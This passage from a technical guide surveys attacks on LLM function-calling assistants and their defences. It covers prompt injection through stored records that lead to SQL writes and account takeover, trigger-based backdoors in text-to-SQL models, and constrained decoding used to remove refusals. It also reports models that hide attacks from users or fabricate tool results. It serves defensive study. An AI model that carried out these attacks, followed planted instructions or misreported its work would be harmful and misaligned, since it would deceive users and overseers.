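| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1,599 | 16.8 | 7.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 706 | 17.6 | 15.3 |
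| Claude 3 Haiku | 519 | 18.5 | 9.8 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1,977 | 18.7 | 11.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 94 | 20.2 | 16.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 1,960 | 20.9 | 14.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,850 | 22.0 | 13.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 799 | 23.2 | 18.5 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 1,691 | 25.7 | 18.4 |
| GPT-5 | 1,599 | 26.3 | 25.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1,962 | 29.9 | 16.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1,832 | 33.8 | 27.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Preview | 599 | 41.9 | 36.2 |

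Model size explains little here. Qwen3 4B did better than Qwen2.5 32B, though it is from a newer generation, while Llama 3.2 3B did worse than Llama 3.1 8B. Refusals were again rare, at 1% or less for every model. GPT-5 still completed the user's task in 94.3% of the attacked runs, often treating the hostile instruction as another step in the task, so a user could easily miss the attack. Claude Sonnet 4.6's low rate is misleading because a spending limit cut many of its runs short.

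These percentages don't predict how often attacks would succeed against a shop's own assistant, because each model tested could run any command on the test machine, which gives an attacker far more options than four fixed functions. Nguyen and colleagues replayed 456 successful attacks in two commercial coding tools that offer the model structured functions, and only 102 (22.4%) succeeded again. The 78% that failed don't measure how much risk structured functions remove, because the replay left out any attacks that fail with free commands but succeed with structured functions.

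The judge was also unreliable. People labelled a sample of the runs and marked 60 in which the model had followed the hostile instruction. The judge missed 24 of these. The sample was chosen to include many difficult cases, so the judge's error rate over all runs is probably lower.

### When the measurement is wrong

Shaw (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*, examined an existing benchmark for indirect injection in which 27 of 43 attacks (62.8%) succeeded against Llama 3.1 8B. When he rebuilt the test with its faults corrected, 0 of 43 succeeded.

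Of the 43 attacks, 39 never reached the models because the old software inserted hostile text only if a description of the data source matched one of four fixed phrases. Otherwise it inserted nothing and gave no warning, yet the benchmark counted all 43 attacks as trials.

The old software also did not check arguments. It recorded a success whenever the model called a function that the attacker wanted to misuse, even if the user's task required the same function. In the shop, a model that ignored the hostile note and correctly refunded 18 euros on order 1047 would count as compromised because it had called `refund_order`. Shaw scored 258 recorded attack runs and found that 21.7% succeeded when judged by function name, compared with 1.2% when judged by arguments. InjecAgent also counts some attacks as successful when the model's next action is to call the attacker's tool, which is sound only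 if the user's task has no use for that tool.

Missing files and records in the simulated office also affected the usefulness figures. Legitimate tasks needed them, and the benchmark counted the resulting failures against whatever defence was being tested. This is why Gemma 4 12B was thought to be unable to use tools, although it made valid calls on all ten of Shaw's simple test tasks. The benchmark also kept only final percentages, with no record of individual calls, so nobody could trace a wrong number to its cause.

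Llama read the hostile text in 41 of the 43 attacks and completed the legitimate part of the task 72% of the time, but it never followed the hostile instruction, so incompetence doesn't explain its new score. Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, by contrast, made no valid call on any of the ten simple tasks. Shaw calls its security unmeasurable because a model must be able to call functions before it can call the wrong one. One of the 43 attacks succeeded against the larger GPT-5.6 Terra, and the model's reply to the user mentioned only that the legitimate task had succeeded.

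Ahmed and Abbas (2026), in *Labels Are Not Endpoints*, found a different scoring fault in their own earlier work on poisoned tool descriptions. Their scoring of whether an attack had succeeded depended partly on whether the description was poisoned, so the same correct behaviour could count as harmless with a clean description and as an attack with a poisoned one. Of 70 runs labelled as attacks or attempted attacks, 58 were authorized work. Three real leaks of protected data remained among 180 distinct requests to four models of about 4 to 8 billion parameters, all from Qwen2.5 7B. Another 84 of the requests, including all 45 to Mistral 7B, produced output that the software couldn't use, and Ahmed and Abbas don't count those as resistance.

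Llama 3.1 8B therefore has an attack rate of 0% in Shaw, 14.1% in Wang and colleagues and 22.0% in Nguyen and colleagues. These results are compatible because the attacks, the routes and the available tools all differed. Shaw, for instance, tested no poisoned descriptions. The results show that a model has no single attack rate that a developer could rely on.

Even for the kind of attack Shaw tested, 0 successes in 43 trials is limited evidence of safety, because the 95% confidence interval for the success rate reaches up to 8.2%. A more serious problem is that Shaw fixed his attacks in advance, whereas a real attacker can see what fails and change the wording (an *adaptive* attack). Shaw warns against reading his result as proof of safety, and cites earlier work in which adaptive attacks broke eight defences against indirect injection, with success rates above 50%.

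Under Damianakis and Psounis's definition, the attacker wants the best possible text *x*. A benchmark samples only a few texts that someone has already written. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are about 10²⁵⁰ possible texts of 50 tokens, so no test can cover them all. In two public competitions, only about 2% of the distinct entries succeeded, but an attacker needs only one that works, and anyone with a customer account can place another order with a reworded note.

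## How does a question become a harmful database query?

Of the shop's four functions, `query_sales` gives an attacker the most options. At worst, a call to `refund_order` refunds the wrong order by up to 200 euros, because the developer wrote the refund code and the model only fills in two values. With `query_sales`, the model writes the code itself, because the function's only argument is a string of SQL, the standard language for reading and changing relational databases.

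An employee who asks for November's mug sales might get this query:

```sql
SELECT SUM(amount) FROM sales
WHERE product = 'mug' AND month = '2026-11'
```

The same argument could hold a query that joins the sales table to the customer table and lists everyone's home address, one that changes every price, or one that deletes a table. All of them pass schema validation, which requires only a string. The query is limited only by the permissions of the account that the backend uses to connect to the database.

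In *prompt-to-SQL injection*, hostile text makes a language model write a harmful database query. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (2026) points out that the attacker doesn't need to know SQL, because a plain-language instruction is enough. Programmers have dealt with a related attack, *SQL injection*, for decades. In that attack, a program pastes a user's input into a query that a programmer wrote, and the database executes part of the input as a command. The standard fix is to send the query and the input separately. This doesn't help against prompt-to-SQL injection, because the model writes the whole query and there is no trusted part to keep separate.

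### From question to query to answer

Pedro, Coimbra and colleagues, in *Prompt-to-SQL Injections in LLM-Integrated Web Applications* (2025), gave the attack its name. They studied it mainly in LangChain, a popular library for connecting language models to databases and other software. LangChain handled a question in three steps:

1. It filled a prompt template with the user's question and a list of the database's tables and columns, and the model wrote an SQL query.
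2. It extracted the query from the model's output and ran it on the database.
3. It added the results to the prompt and sent everything back to the model, which wrote a reply.

The simpler version, called a chain, ran one query per question. The agent version let the model read the results and write more queries before replying. In both versions, the model translates the question and reads the results, so hostile text can reach it through the question in step 1 or through stored records in step 3.

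To test these attacks, the researchers built a job-listings site with a GPT-3.5 assistant whose database account could run any statement on any table. They ran each attack 20 times. LangChain's standard template did not forbid changes to the data, and the assistant deleted a table, altered records and listed every user's details every time an attacker asked it to.

The researchers then added rules to the prompt. One forbade changes to the database. A blunt request to ignore it failed, but a request that also gave the model a new role succeeded every time. Another rule gave the ID of the logged-in user and told the model to return only that user's data. An attacker could get around it by claiming to be someone else. The model couldn't check the claim, because the real ID was also just text in its prompt. Fei and colleagues (2026) found in *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control*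 that newer models still often broke access rules in the prompt, sometimes after reasoning about them correctly.

The indirect attacks began with a job posting that contained an instruction. When another user later asked about jobs, the model wrote a harmless query, but the results included the posting. In one attack, the assistant then told the user that there were no jobs. This attack worked in every run with the chain and in 60% of runs with the agent.

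A more serious attack took several queries, so it needed the agent. After reading the posting, the model wrote a query that replaced a victim's email address with the attacker's, then another that answered the original question, so the user saw nothing unusual. The attacker could then reset the victim's password and take over the account. The attack worked in every run. In the shop, a delivery note could trigger the same attack when an employee asks about recent orders, if the assistant's database account can change customer records.

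Pedro and colleagues repeated the attacks on six other models. The attacks worked on nearly every model that was capable enough to run the assistant. PaLM 2 and Llama 2 70B changed the email address but failed to hide the change. The smallest model tested had 30 billion parameters, so the results don't show how a small front-end model would behave.

### Attacks on five real applications

The researchers also hired two security analysts to attack local copies of five open-source applications. Each analyst had up to three hours per application.

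| Application | Model | Harmful write requested in the chat | False answer caused by a stored record | Harmful write caused by a stored record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dataherald | GPT-4 | Blocked by code | Succeeded | Blocked by code |
| streamlit_agent-sql_db | GPT-3.5 | Succeeded | Succeeded | Failed |
| streamlit_agent-sql_db | GPT-4 | Succeeded | Succeeded | Succeeded |
| streamlit_agent-mrkl | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | Succeeded | Succeeded | Succeeded |
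| qabot | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | Succeeded | Succeeded | Succeeded |
| Na2SQL | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | Succeeded | Succeeded | Blocked by code |

Counted separately for each model, the code left 23 attacks possible, and the analysts succeeded in 22. None of the applications restricted which data each user could read, so the analysts could not test whether they could bypass such restrictions.

The two limits enforced in code worked whatever the attacker wrote. Dataherald rejects any query that would change data, which rules out both kinds of harmful write. Na2SQL runs only one query per question, so a stored record that the model reads in the results can't trigger another. But Na2SQL still ran harmful writes that an analyst requested in the chat, and attacks that produce false answers worked in all five applications because they need neither a write nor a second query.

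Pedro and colleagues also fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model to write attacks automatically, with up to 40 attempts at each. It succeeded in 9 of 11 cases against GPT-3.5 and 2 of 12 against GPT-4. The human analysts succeeded in all 12 GPT-4 cases, so the lower automated success rate does not show that a better model solves the problem. A later article, *Words Become SQL* (Pedro, Coimbra and colleagues, 2025), calls GPT-4's extra resistance incidental and advises against depending on it.

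### What has changed since GPT-4

Newer models still write harmful queries. In *Data Agents Under Attack*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted SQL in database fields and column comments, then gave an assistant an ordinary analysis task. They counted any unauthorized effect as a success. In DB-GPT, an open-source data assistant, the attack succeeded in 44% of tests with Claude Sonnet 4.6, 48% with GPT-5.2, and 24% with both Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2. With only 25 tests per model, the differences between models could easily be due to chance.

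The rates are lower than those on the job-listings site, but this is not good evidence that models have become safer. Pedro and colleagues refined their attacks until they worked, whereas Wang and colleagues set theirs in advance.

Two commercial services did better, with attack success rates of 0% for Databricks and 24% for BigQuery. The Databricks assistant often cited a policy when it declined. Both services also ran under their own access controls, so the tests can't show how much of the protection came from the model.

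False answers were much harder to prevent. When a planted document contained a false rule for a calculation, Databricks reported the attacker's figure in 80% of tests and BigQuery in 84%. DeepAnalyze, an open-source assistant with an 8-billion-parameter model, resisted all the planted SQL but reported the attacker's figure in all 25 tests of this kind.

Some developers still leave out basic checks. Vulners' *CVE-2026-33324* reports that SQLBot, up to version 1.7.0, ran the model's SQL without validating it. *Words Become SQL* mentions other known flaws, including cases where attackers got around the restrictions on tools that were supposed to be read-only.

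In *When Prompts Become Payloads*, Motlagh, Hajizadeh and colleagues (2026) tested three filters around GPT-4o: a keyword check on the question, a small guard model (a fine-tuned Phi-3-mini) that also reads the question, and a check of the finished SQL for forbidden words and characters. The guard model and SQL check together caught 95% of disguised requests and every attack in the other four categories, but wrongly flagged 2.7% of legitimate questions. Adding the keyword check caught no further attacks and raised the false alarm rate to 4.9%.

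In the shop, the SQL check would flag some legitimate queries, because its forbidden words include `JOIN`, `GROUP` and `BY`. For example, an employee who wants sales by product needs a query with `GROUP BY`. Motlagh and colleagues report no false alarms for this check on its own, so the legitimate questions they tested presumably didn't need these words.

### Backdoored translators

A model can also write harmful queries because somebody trained it to. A *backdoor* is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain signal, the *trigger*. The shop could get a backdoor by downloading a ready-made translator or by fine-tuning its own model on examples from an outside source. Small models are especially exposed because developers often download and fine-tune them.

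TrojanSQL demonstrated the idea in 2023. *Enhancing security in text-to-SQL systems* (Chafik, Ezzini and Berrada, 2025) describes its two kinds of harmful query. One tampers with a query's condition, and the other adds the results of another query. The attacker typically had to poison about half the training data, according to *Are Your LLM-based Text-to-SQL Models Secure?* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). A developer who looked through such a dataset would have a good chance of noticing the poisoning.

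Lin and colleagues needed far less poisoned data for their own attack, ToxicSQL. Their triggers are small changes to a question, such as an unusual word or a doubled question mark. Each poisoned training example pairs a question containing a trigger with a harmful query. The query might leave out the condition that limits which rows it returns, or delete a table after giving the correct answer.

Tests of the attack used T5-Base, a model with 220 million parameters. With about 31 poisoned examples for 7,000 clean ones (a poisoning rate of 0.44%), 79.4% of questions with the trigger produced a working query without its condition. The attack still succeeded 61% of the time with about 17 poisoned examples, but 8 had no effect.

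Poisoning more of the training data made the backdoor harder to notice. With 0.44% of the data poisoned, the model's accuracy on ordinary questions dropped from 61.5% to 56.3%. With 4.47% poisoned, accuracy was 60.9%, so a developer who tested only ordinary questions would see almost no difference. The attack succeeded up to 85.8% of the time at that level. It also succeeded 71% to 78% of the time on T5-Small, which has 60 million parameters, close to the size of Thimble and Needle 2.

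Further training on clean data did not remove the backdoor. It lowered one attack's success rate from 80.3% to 77.6% and raised another's from 75.1% to 77.1%. Two programs that check SQL for errors and poor style also missed every harmful query. That is weak evidence against security filters, because a query that deletes a table can be well written. A filter that allows only read queries would reject that query, whether the model wrote it because of a backdoor, an injection or an ordinary mistake.

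### Four defences for one customer's query

Suppose the shop now lets customers query the database about their own orders. Customer 5 asks how much she has spent in 2026, but the model writes a query that adds up everyone's orders:

```sql
SELECT SUM(amount) FROM orders WHERE year = 2026
```

Pedro and colleagues developed four defences against such queries and combined them in LangShield, an extension for LangChain.

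| Defence | Deterministic? | What it stopped in their tests |
|---|---|---|
| Statement filtering | Yes | Harmful writes |
| Query rewriting | Yes | Reading other users' data |
| Preloading data | Partly | Reading other users' data |
| Guard model | No | Instructions in stored records |

**Statement filtering** parses each query and permits only approved kinds of statement, such as `SELECT`, which reads data. It takes 0.7 milliseconds on average. The filter would stop the model from deleting the orders table, but it lets through customer 5's query, which adds up everyone's orders, because that is also a `SELECT`.

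A query that only reads data can also cause harm in other ways. One of the test attacks in *When Prompts Become Payloads* uses a `SELECT` to read a file on the database server. A `SELECT` can also take a very long time. In Wang and colleagues' tests of data assistants, one assistant was unresponsive for 30 minutes after a query combined every row of one table with every row of another. Each table had 13.8 million rows. Preventing this requires a limit on how long a query can run or how much memory it can use.

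**Query rewriting** changes which rows the query can see. The developer lists the tables that hold personal data and the condition that applies to each. The backend then replaces every mention of such a table with a smaller one that contains only the current user's rows:

```sql
SELECT SUM(amount)
FROM (SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer_id = 5) AS own_orders
WHERE year = 2026
```

The customer now gets her own total, even though the model's query was wrong. The number 5 has to come from the login session, not the model. A user then gains nothing by claiming to be customer 6, and a backdoor that makes the model omit its own condition can't remove the one the backend adds.

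Rewriting takes about 1.9 milliseconds. It misses any table that the developer forgot to list, and a mistake in the parser could leave a protected table exposed. It also does little about employees, who are allowed to see every customer's orders. The researchers left database permissions out of LangShield because those belong in the database itself, but recommend using them as well.

**Preloading data** puts customer 5's orders into the prompt before the model reads her question, so the model may not need a query. Deterministic code chooses which data to load, but in LangShield the model can still write a query if it finds the preloaded data insufficient. Preloading therefore guarantees that she can't read other customers' orders only if the shop also removes the query function. The method suits small amounts of data, since every preloaded order makes the prompt longer. If the orders include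 delivery notes, any hostile text in the notes also enters the prompt.

**A guard model** is a second language model that reads the query results before the main model does and stops the process if they seem to contain an attack. It is the only one of the four defences that addresses false answers. GPT-3.5, used as the guard, caught 55% of 60 attacks when it saw only the results, and all 60 when it also saw the user's question and wrote out its reasoning before deciding. In a larger test, the final version missed about 5 of 1,120 attacks.

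The guard raised no false alarms on 150 harmless results, but with a sample of that size the true rate could be as high as 2.4% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). The analysts wrote some of the 1,120 attacks themselves, to fool the assistant rather than the guard, and the rest were machine-written variations. An attacker who knew about the guard could try to fool both. The guard acts only after the database has run the query, so it can't undo a deletion.

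These defences examine one query or one set of results at a time, but some leaks come from combining two queries. Suppose the shop lets a marketing employee see total sales but not what any single customer spent. If the northern region has only one customer, the employee can get the total for all regions and the total without the north, then subtract to find what that customer spent, even though neither query returns an individual's data. In *Data Agents Under Attack*, attacks that combined permitted queries like this succeeded in 16% to 44% of tests across the four models in DB-GPT.

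### Query templates instead of free SQL

Pedro and colleagues' first recommendation to developers is to avoid letting the model write SQL at all. A *parameterised query template* is a query that the developer writes in advance, with gaps for values. For customer 5's question, the shop could offer a function `my_spending(start, end)` that runs this template:

```sql
SELECT SUM(amount) FROM orders
WHERE customer_id = :session_customer
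  AND order_date BETWEEN :start AND :end
```

The model supplies only the two dates, and the backend takes the customer's number from her login session. The database receives these values separately from the query, so it treats hostile text in `start` as an invalid date, not a command. This long-standing fix for SQL injection works here because a programmer wrote the query instead of the model. Even if an attacker controls everything the model writes, the function can at worst return the customer's own total for the wrong dates.

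*Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026), a survey of systems that translate questions into queries, also recommends parameterised queries, along with read-only execution and checks on the output. Parameters alone aren't enough if the model writes the rest of the query, because that text can be harmful too.

Templates can answer fewer questions than free SQL. For example, free SQL could find the weekday on which customer 5 spends the most, but `my_spending` can't. The developer can make templates more flexible by offering a few fixed choices. A gap in a template can hold a value but not a column name, so ordinary code has to match each choice to an approved column. With five measures, six ways of grouping and four time periods, one function could produce 120 different reports, all from SQL that the developer controls.

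Letting a small model write free SQL is also less useful, because it often writes the wrong query. In Lin and colleagues' tests on Spider, a standard collection of questions and databases, clean versions of T5-Small, T5-Base and the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder gave correct results for 53%, 62% and 66% of questions. An employee may spot and correct a bad query, but a customer who sees only the total probably can't.

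Even with templates, the marketing employee could work out one customer's spending by subtracting the other regions' totals from the overall total, if the templates offer both. A template can also return delivery notes that contain an instruction to the model, which may then give a false answer. The shop can avoid that by displaying the results directly instead of sending them back to the model.

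The shop could reasonably use templates for most customer questions and add new ones as it learns what people ask. Its analysts may still need free-form SQL because they can't predict their questions. They could use it on a read-only copy of the sales tables that leaves out customers' names and addresses, with a time limit on each query.

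## What do schemas guarantee, and what do they take away?

A schema restricts `refund_order` much more than `query_sales`, because the first accepts two numbers and the second accepts any text. The software can apply a schema after the model has written a call or while it is writing one. Both keep malformed calls away from the payment code, but applying the schema during writing also changes what the model can answer.

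### Checking a call after or during generation

In *validation after generation*, the model writes freely, and code then parses the text and checks it against the schema. If the model answers a refund request with "Sorry, I can't do that", the parse fails and the backend does nothing, so the refusal still works even though the software handles it as an error. The application can then show the customer the model's reply, report an error or ask the model to try again.

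In *constrained decoding*, a separate program checks before each token which tokens could still continue a valid output and sets the probability of all the others to zero (*Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations*, 2026). This needs no change to the model or the prompt. Agarwal, Joshi and Rojkova (2025), in *Think Inside the JSON*, contrast it with prompting and fine-tuning, which make valid output more likely but can't guarantee it.

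The shop's server still has to validate each call, because it can't verify that the customer's phone enforced the schema. *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (2026) also cites a comparison of six schema-enforcing programs on ten thousand real schemas, in which support for schema features varied substantially. If the shop's program ignores the 200-euro maximum, for example, the model can still write a refund of 5,000 euros.

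### The arithmetic of masking

Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, give the calculation for one token. Let *p*(*z*) be the model's probability for the next token *z*, given the prompt and the text so far, and let *A* be the set of tokens that can still lead to a valid output. The new probability is

*q*(*z*) = *p*(*z*) / α if *z* is in *A*, and *q*(*z*) = 0 otherwise,

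where α is the sum of *p*(*a*) over all tokens *a* in *A*. Setting the other tokens to zero is called *masking*, and dividing by α (*renormalising*) makes the remaining probabilities add up to 1 again.

Suppose a customer asks the shop's assistant to refund every order of the week to one card. The application requires the model to begin its answer with one of the four function names. With invented probabilities, the first token might look like this:

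| First token | Before masking | After masking |
|---|---|---|
| "I", as in "I can't do that" | 0.90 | 0 |
| "refund" | 0.06 | 0.60 |
| "send" | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| "list" | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| "query" | 0.01 | 0.10 |

Here α is 0.10, so every permitted token becomes ten times as likely. A model that would have refused nine times in ten now always proposes a call, and it starts a refund six times in ten. If the application always takes the most likely token, the model starts a refund every time.

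Reddy and colleagues measure the distortion as log(1/α), which is 0 when the model would have written a valid token anyway and about 2.3 in this example (using natural logarithms). The distortion adds up over the tokens of an answer and can make the answer less accurate, because the model has to continue from text it would rarely have written itself. Under a strict JSON format, a 1-billion-parameter model solved 15.2% of a set of school maths problems, compared with 39.0% when it first wrote an unconstrained draft and then a constrained answer based on that draft.

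*Constrained Decoding* (2026) reaches a more favourable conclusion. With the same prompt and expected format, constrained output was at least as accurate as free output, and up to 17.4% better. The two results are compatible because Reddy and colleagues' draft gives the model extra text to work from. Both papers study tasks whose correct answer fits the required format, unlike a refusal in plain English.

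Masking one token at a time also differs from generating many complete answers and keeping the valid ones. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) proves that the two methods give the same probabilities at a given step only if every permitted token is equally likely to lead to a valid ending. The mask checks whether each token can lead to a valid ending, but not how likely the model is to reach one.

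### What a valid refund call proves

Suppose the model writes `refund_order(1047, 18)` and the call passes the schema.

| The schema proves | The schema leaves open |
|---|---|
| The text is well-formed JSON | Who is logged in |
| The function is one of the four | Whether this person may use it |
| The order number is a whole number | Whether order 1047 exists, and whose it is |
| The amount is between 0 and 200 | What the customer paid, and whether the shop has already refunded it |
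| Both compulsory fields are there | Whether the customer asked for this refund |

The shop's schema also doesn't guarantee that the model's output contains only the two expected fields, because JSON Schema permits extra fields unless the developer forbids them. If the backend copied every field into its request to the payment provider, the model could add one naming a different card. The developer can prevent this by setting `additionalProperties` to false and writing backend code that reads only the two fields.

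The shop could generate a new schema for each session, with the customer's own order numbers as the only allowed values. The model then couldn't write 1048. This protection comes from the database lookup that produced the list, and the list can go out of date, for instance if the customer gets the same refund in another browser window. The backend therefore still has to check ownership and earlier refunds when it executes the call.

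### When the grammar leaves no room for refusal

If a schema permits only a refund call containing two numbers, the model has no way to write "I can't do that". Zhang, Lu and Li (2026) state formally in *Grammar-Constrained Decoding Can Jailbreak LLMs into Generating Malicious Code* that when a grammar permits none of the refusals a model has learned, the probability of refusal is exactly zero, however strongly safety training favoured it. Because this training mostly teaches refusals in ordinary language, even a harmless grammar can exclude them.

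The researchers call the resulting attack CodeSpear. They gave ten models 502 requests for malicious programs, taken from two safety benchmarks, and required each answer to follow the standard grammar of a programming language. Another language model judged whether each answer was harmful and whether the code did what was requested.

| Models | Harmful answers, free (%) | Harmful answers, constrained (%) | Code fits the request, free (%) | Code fits the request, constrained (%) |
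|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five local models, 7 to 32 billion parameters | 54.9 | 81.8 | 36.6 | 54.6 |
| Five models behind commercial APIs | 22.0 | 67.4 | 11.0 | 36.6 |

The commercial models changed more, probably because they had refused more often before. Losing the ability to refuse didn't always make a model more useful to the attacker. On one benchmark, Llama 3 8B's share of harmful answers rose from 48.7% to 70.1%, but the share of code that fitted the request fell from 34.0% to 27.0%. In a sample of 100 answers, the judge's ratings matched human ratings for 87% on harm and 85% on fit.

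Under the grammar, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini often wrote a statement that does nothing, which amounts to refusing in code. When the researchers changed the grammar to exclude that statement, GPT-5's share of harmful answers on one benchmark rose from 55.5% to 70.3%.

The proposed remedy, CodeShield, is further training that teaches a model to prefer an ordinary refusal first, harmless code unrelated to the request second, and harmful code last. The harmless examples vary widely, so a grammar can't easily exclude them all without also excluding what a malicious program needs.

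With the grammar applied, CodeShield cut Qwen2.5-Coder 7B's share of harmful answers from 83.1% to 5.6%. Training on the same harmful requests, but with only ordinary refusals as the preferred answers, left the share at 77.4%. CodeShield also brought two other models below 8%. When an attacker could revise the grammar up to ten times per request, the share never exceeded 12.6% for any model on any benchmark. On two further benchmarks, which tested ordinary programming, first-attempt success hardly changed for the two Qwen models but fell from 53.7% to 46.9% for Llama 3 8B.

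In these tests the attacker chose the grammar. In the shop the developer chooses it, and may remove refusal without noticing. The effect differs by function:

- `refund_order` has no field that could hold a refusal.
- `send_message` has one, but if the model writes "I can't help with that" in `body`, the backend sends that sentence to the recipient.
- `query_sales` accepts any string, so the database would receive the refusal as a query and return an error.

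CodeShield's approach doesn't suit a front-end model well. The equivalent of harmless code would be a harmless call, such as listing the customer's orders instead of refunding them. The customer would be puzzled, and the application couldn't tell the refusal from a mistake. Zhang, Lu and Li also tested only requests for programs, so the size of the effect on function calls is unknown.

The same kind of exclusion can stop a model from doing legitimate work. *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* (Li, Zhang and Lv, 2026) describes a business assistant that had to look things up with tools and then give its final answer in a fixed JSON format. When the format was enforced, several open models stopped calling tools. Li, Zhang and Lv traced this to the mask, which blocked the marker that opens a tool call in the Qwen family's format. The models still produced valid JSON, and one filled a field with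 "Simulated Web Search Results" without having searched. The remedy was to let the model finish its tool calls before applying the format, and to apply it only to the final answer.

### Schemas that carry hostile text

A schema can add text as well as remove options. If it fixes the exact content of a field, constrained decoding makes the model write that content regardless of its training, and the model then continues from the forced text. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested attacks of this kind on 13 models in *When Grammar Guides the Attack*. The attacker supplied both the prompt and the schema, and tried to make the model write harmful text in the remaining free fields.

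The simpler attack writes the harmful request into the schema in plain words. It succeeded 95.8% of the time on average against GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. When a small model trained to recognise unsafe text checked the schema first, the success rate fell to 7.9%.

A second attack splits the request between the prompt and the schema, so that neither looks harmful alone. Against GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b, its average success rates over five benchmarks ranged from 94.3% to 99.5%. The same schema check lowered them by less than two percentage points. When a second copy of GPT-4o read the prompt and the schema together before the first copy answered, the attack still succeeded 75.8% of the time, down from 99.8%.

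Small models respond differently. In a test of 50 requests against Llama 3 8B, the simpler attack succeeded 84% of the time. The divided attack succeeded only 24% of the time, because the model often couldn't put the request back together. A shop with a small model would therefore be more at risk from the simpler attack, which a schema check can catch.

Safety training helped only partly. Training Llama 3 8B to disrupt harmful internal states as they form cut the simpler attack's success rate from 84% to 32%, but combining that attack with a hostile prompt raised it to 78%.

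This attack requires changing the developer's schema, which a customer who can only type requests can't do. A customer who runs the model on his own phone can change the schema, but he can already send the shop's server any call he likes.

Even when the developer owns the schema, its field names can affect the model's answers, because the model writes each field's name before its value. Le (2026), in *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding*, replaced the field name "steps" with an instruction to solve the problem step by step. On school maths problems, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rose from 81.3% to 89.1%, but Llama 3.2 3B's fell from 60.5% to 48.5%. A developer who renames a field should therefore retest the model.

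The developer can also accidentally let strangers' text into the schema. If the backend fills the list of allowed recipients with display names that customers chose, a customer can put an instruction in his name. Using internal account numbers instead would avoid this.

Third-party schemas are a greater risk. A hostile tool description can only influence the model, but a hostile schema with constrained decoding can force it to write particular text. For example, the courier's server could require a fixed sentence in every parcel-tracking call. The model would have to write that sentence no matter how well it resisted prompt injection, and the sentence might then affect later calls. *When Grammar Guides the Attack* doesn't test this attack, so nobody knows how often it would succeed. The shop can prevent it by writing its own schema for the courier's function that allows only a tracking number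 in a fixed format.

*When Grammar Guides the Attack* also proposes reserving refusal tokens that no user's grammar can block. The companies that run the models would have to add these tokens. A developer who controls the schema can get a similar result by making refusal one of the permitted answers.

### Putting "reject", "ask" and "none" in the schema

The shop's schema could permit four kinds of answer:

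```json
{"outcome": "call", "name": "refund_order",
 "arguments": {"order_id": 1047, "amount": 18}}
{"outcome": "ask", "missing": "order_id"}
{"outcome": "reject", "reason": "not_allowed"}
{"outcome": "none"}
```

The model chooses "ask" when a necessary detail is missing, "reject" when it judges the request harmful, and "none" when no function fits. It picks the missing detail or the reason from fixed lists, and ordinary code turns its choice into a sentence for the customer. If the model wrote the question itself, an instruction hidden in a delivery note could make it show the customer an attacker's words.

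Permitting an answer doesn't make it likely, however. Suppose the earlier list of function names also includes "reject", and the model gives it a probability of 0.01, leaving 0.89 for "I". α is now 0.11, so after masking, "reject" has a probability of about 9% and "refund" about 55%. Masking divides the probability that the model had given to an English refusal among all the permitted tokens, in proportion to what they already had, so "reject" gets only a small part of it.

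Lee (2026), in *Repair, Not Improvement*, measured this effect on three small Qwen3 models. Each request came with ten tools and the option "None". For 200 requests one of the tools was suitable, and for another 200 none was. The models either answered freely or had to write exactly one of the eleven options. The English results were:

| Model | Correctly chose "None", free (%) | Correctly chose "None", constrained (%) | Chose the right tool, free (%) | Chose the right tool, constrained (%) |
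|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 65.0 | 35.5 | 26.0 | 43.0 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 77.0 | 50.5 | 33.8 | 45.0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 57.0 | 48.2 | 12.9 | 72.5 |

The constraint made all three models better at picking a tool and worse at declining, even though they could always choose "None". Most of the 4B model's gain in picking tools came from limiting its answer to one line. In Korean, the 1.7B model's score on declining fell by 24.5 points, while the other two models' scores hardly changed.

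Lee also recorded how much probability the mask removed from the first token. This amount strongly predicted whether the constraint would hurt an answer, but only when it was above about 0.48. This fits the invented example, where most of the probability lay outside the list. Lee found the threshold after seeing the data, and all the results come from one program for running models, so other software could behave differently.

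Some models get better at declining under the same kind of constraint. Lee, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools*, tested four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on 995 requests that no tool could serve, again with "None" as an option. With the constraint, accuracy fell from 83.6% to 60.9% for Qwen2.5-3B, but rose from 43.6% to 72.3% for Llama 3.2 3B and from 53.5% to 66.2% for Llama 3.1 8B. Qwen2.5-7B stayed at 78%. Renaming the tools to match names that Qwen2.5-3B tended to produce raised its constrained score to 74.5%.

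The shop therefore has to test its own model with the constraint switched on, and include requests that should lead to "ask", "reject" or "none". It should probably also put such requests in the fine-tuning data. *Abstain-R1* (2026) describes a 3-billion-parameter model that learned to decline unanswerable questions and explain what was missing, because its training rewarded both. The paper concludes that this behaviour doesn't appear automatically with size or standard training. The experiment involved answering questions, not calling functions, but a model fine-tuned only on completed calls is probably even less likely to learn to choose "reject".

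None of these outcomes is a security control. The backend can safely accept "reject" without checking it, because doing nothing refunds no money. But a proposed call is no evidence that the request is harmless, so the backend has to check it as strictly as it would if the model had no "reject" option. A language model that reviews permissions in a fixed format also needs a way to answer "deny" or "unsure", and may still give those answers too rarely.

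### Commands, clarifications and rejections in a smart building

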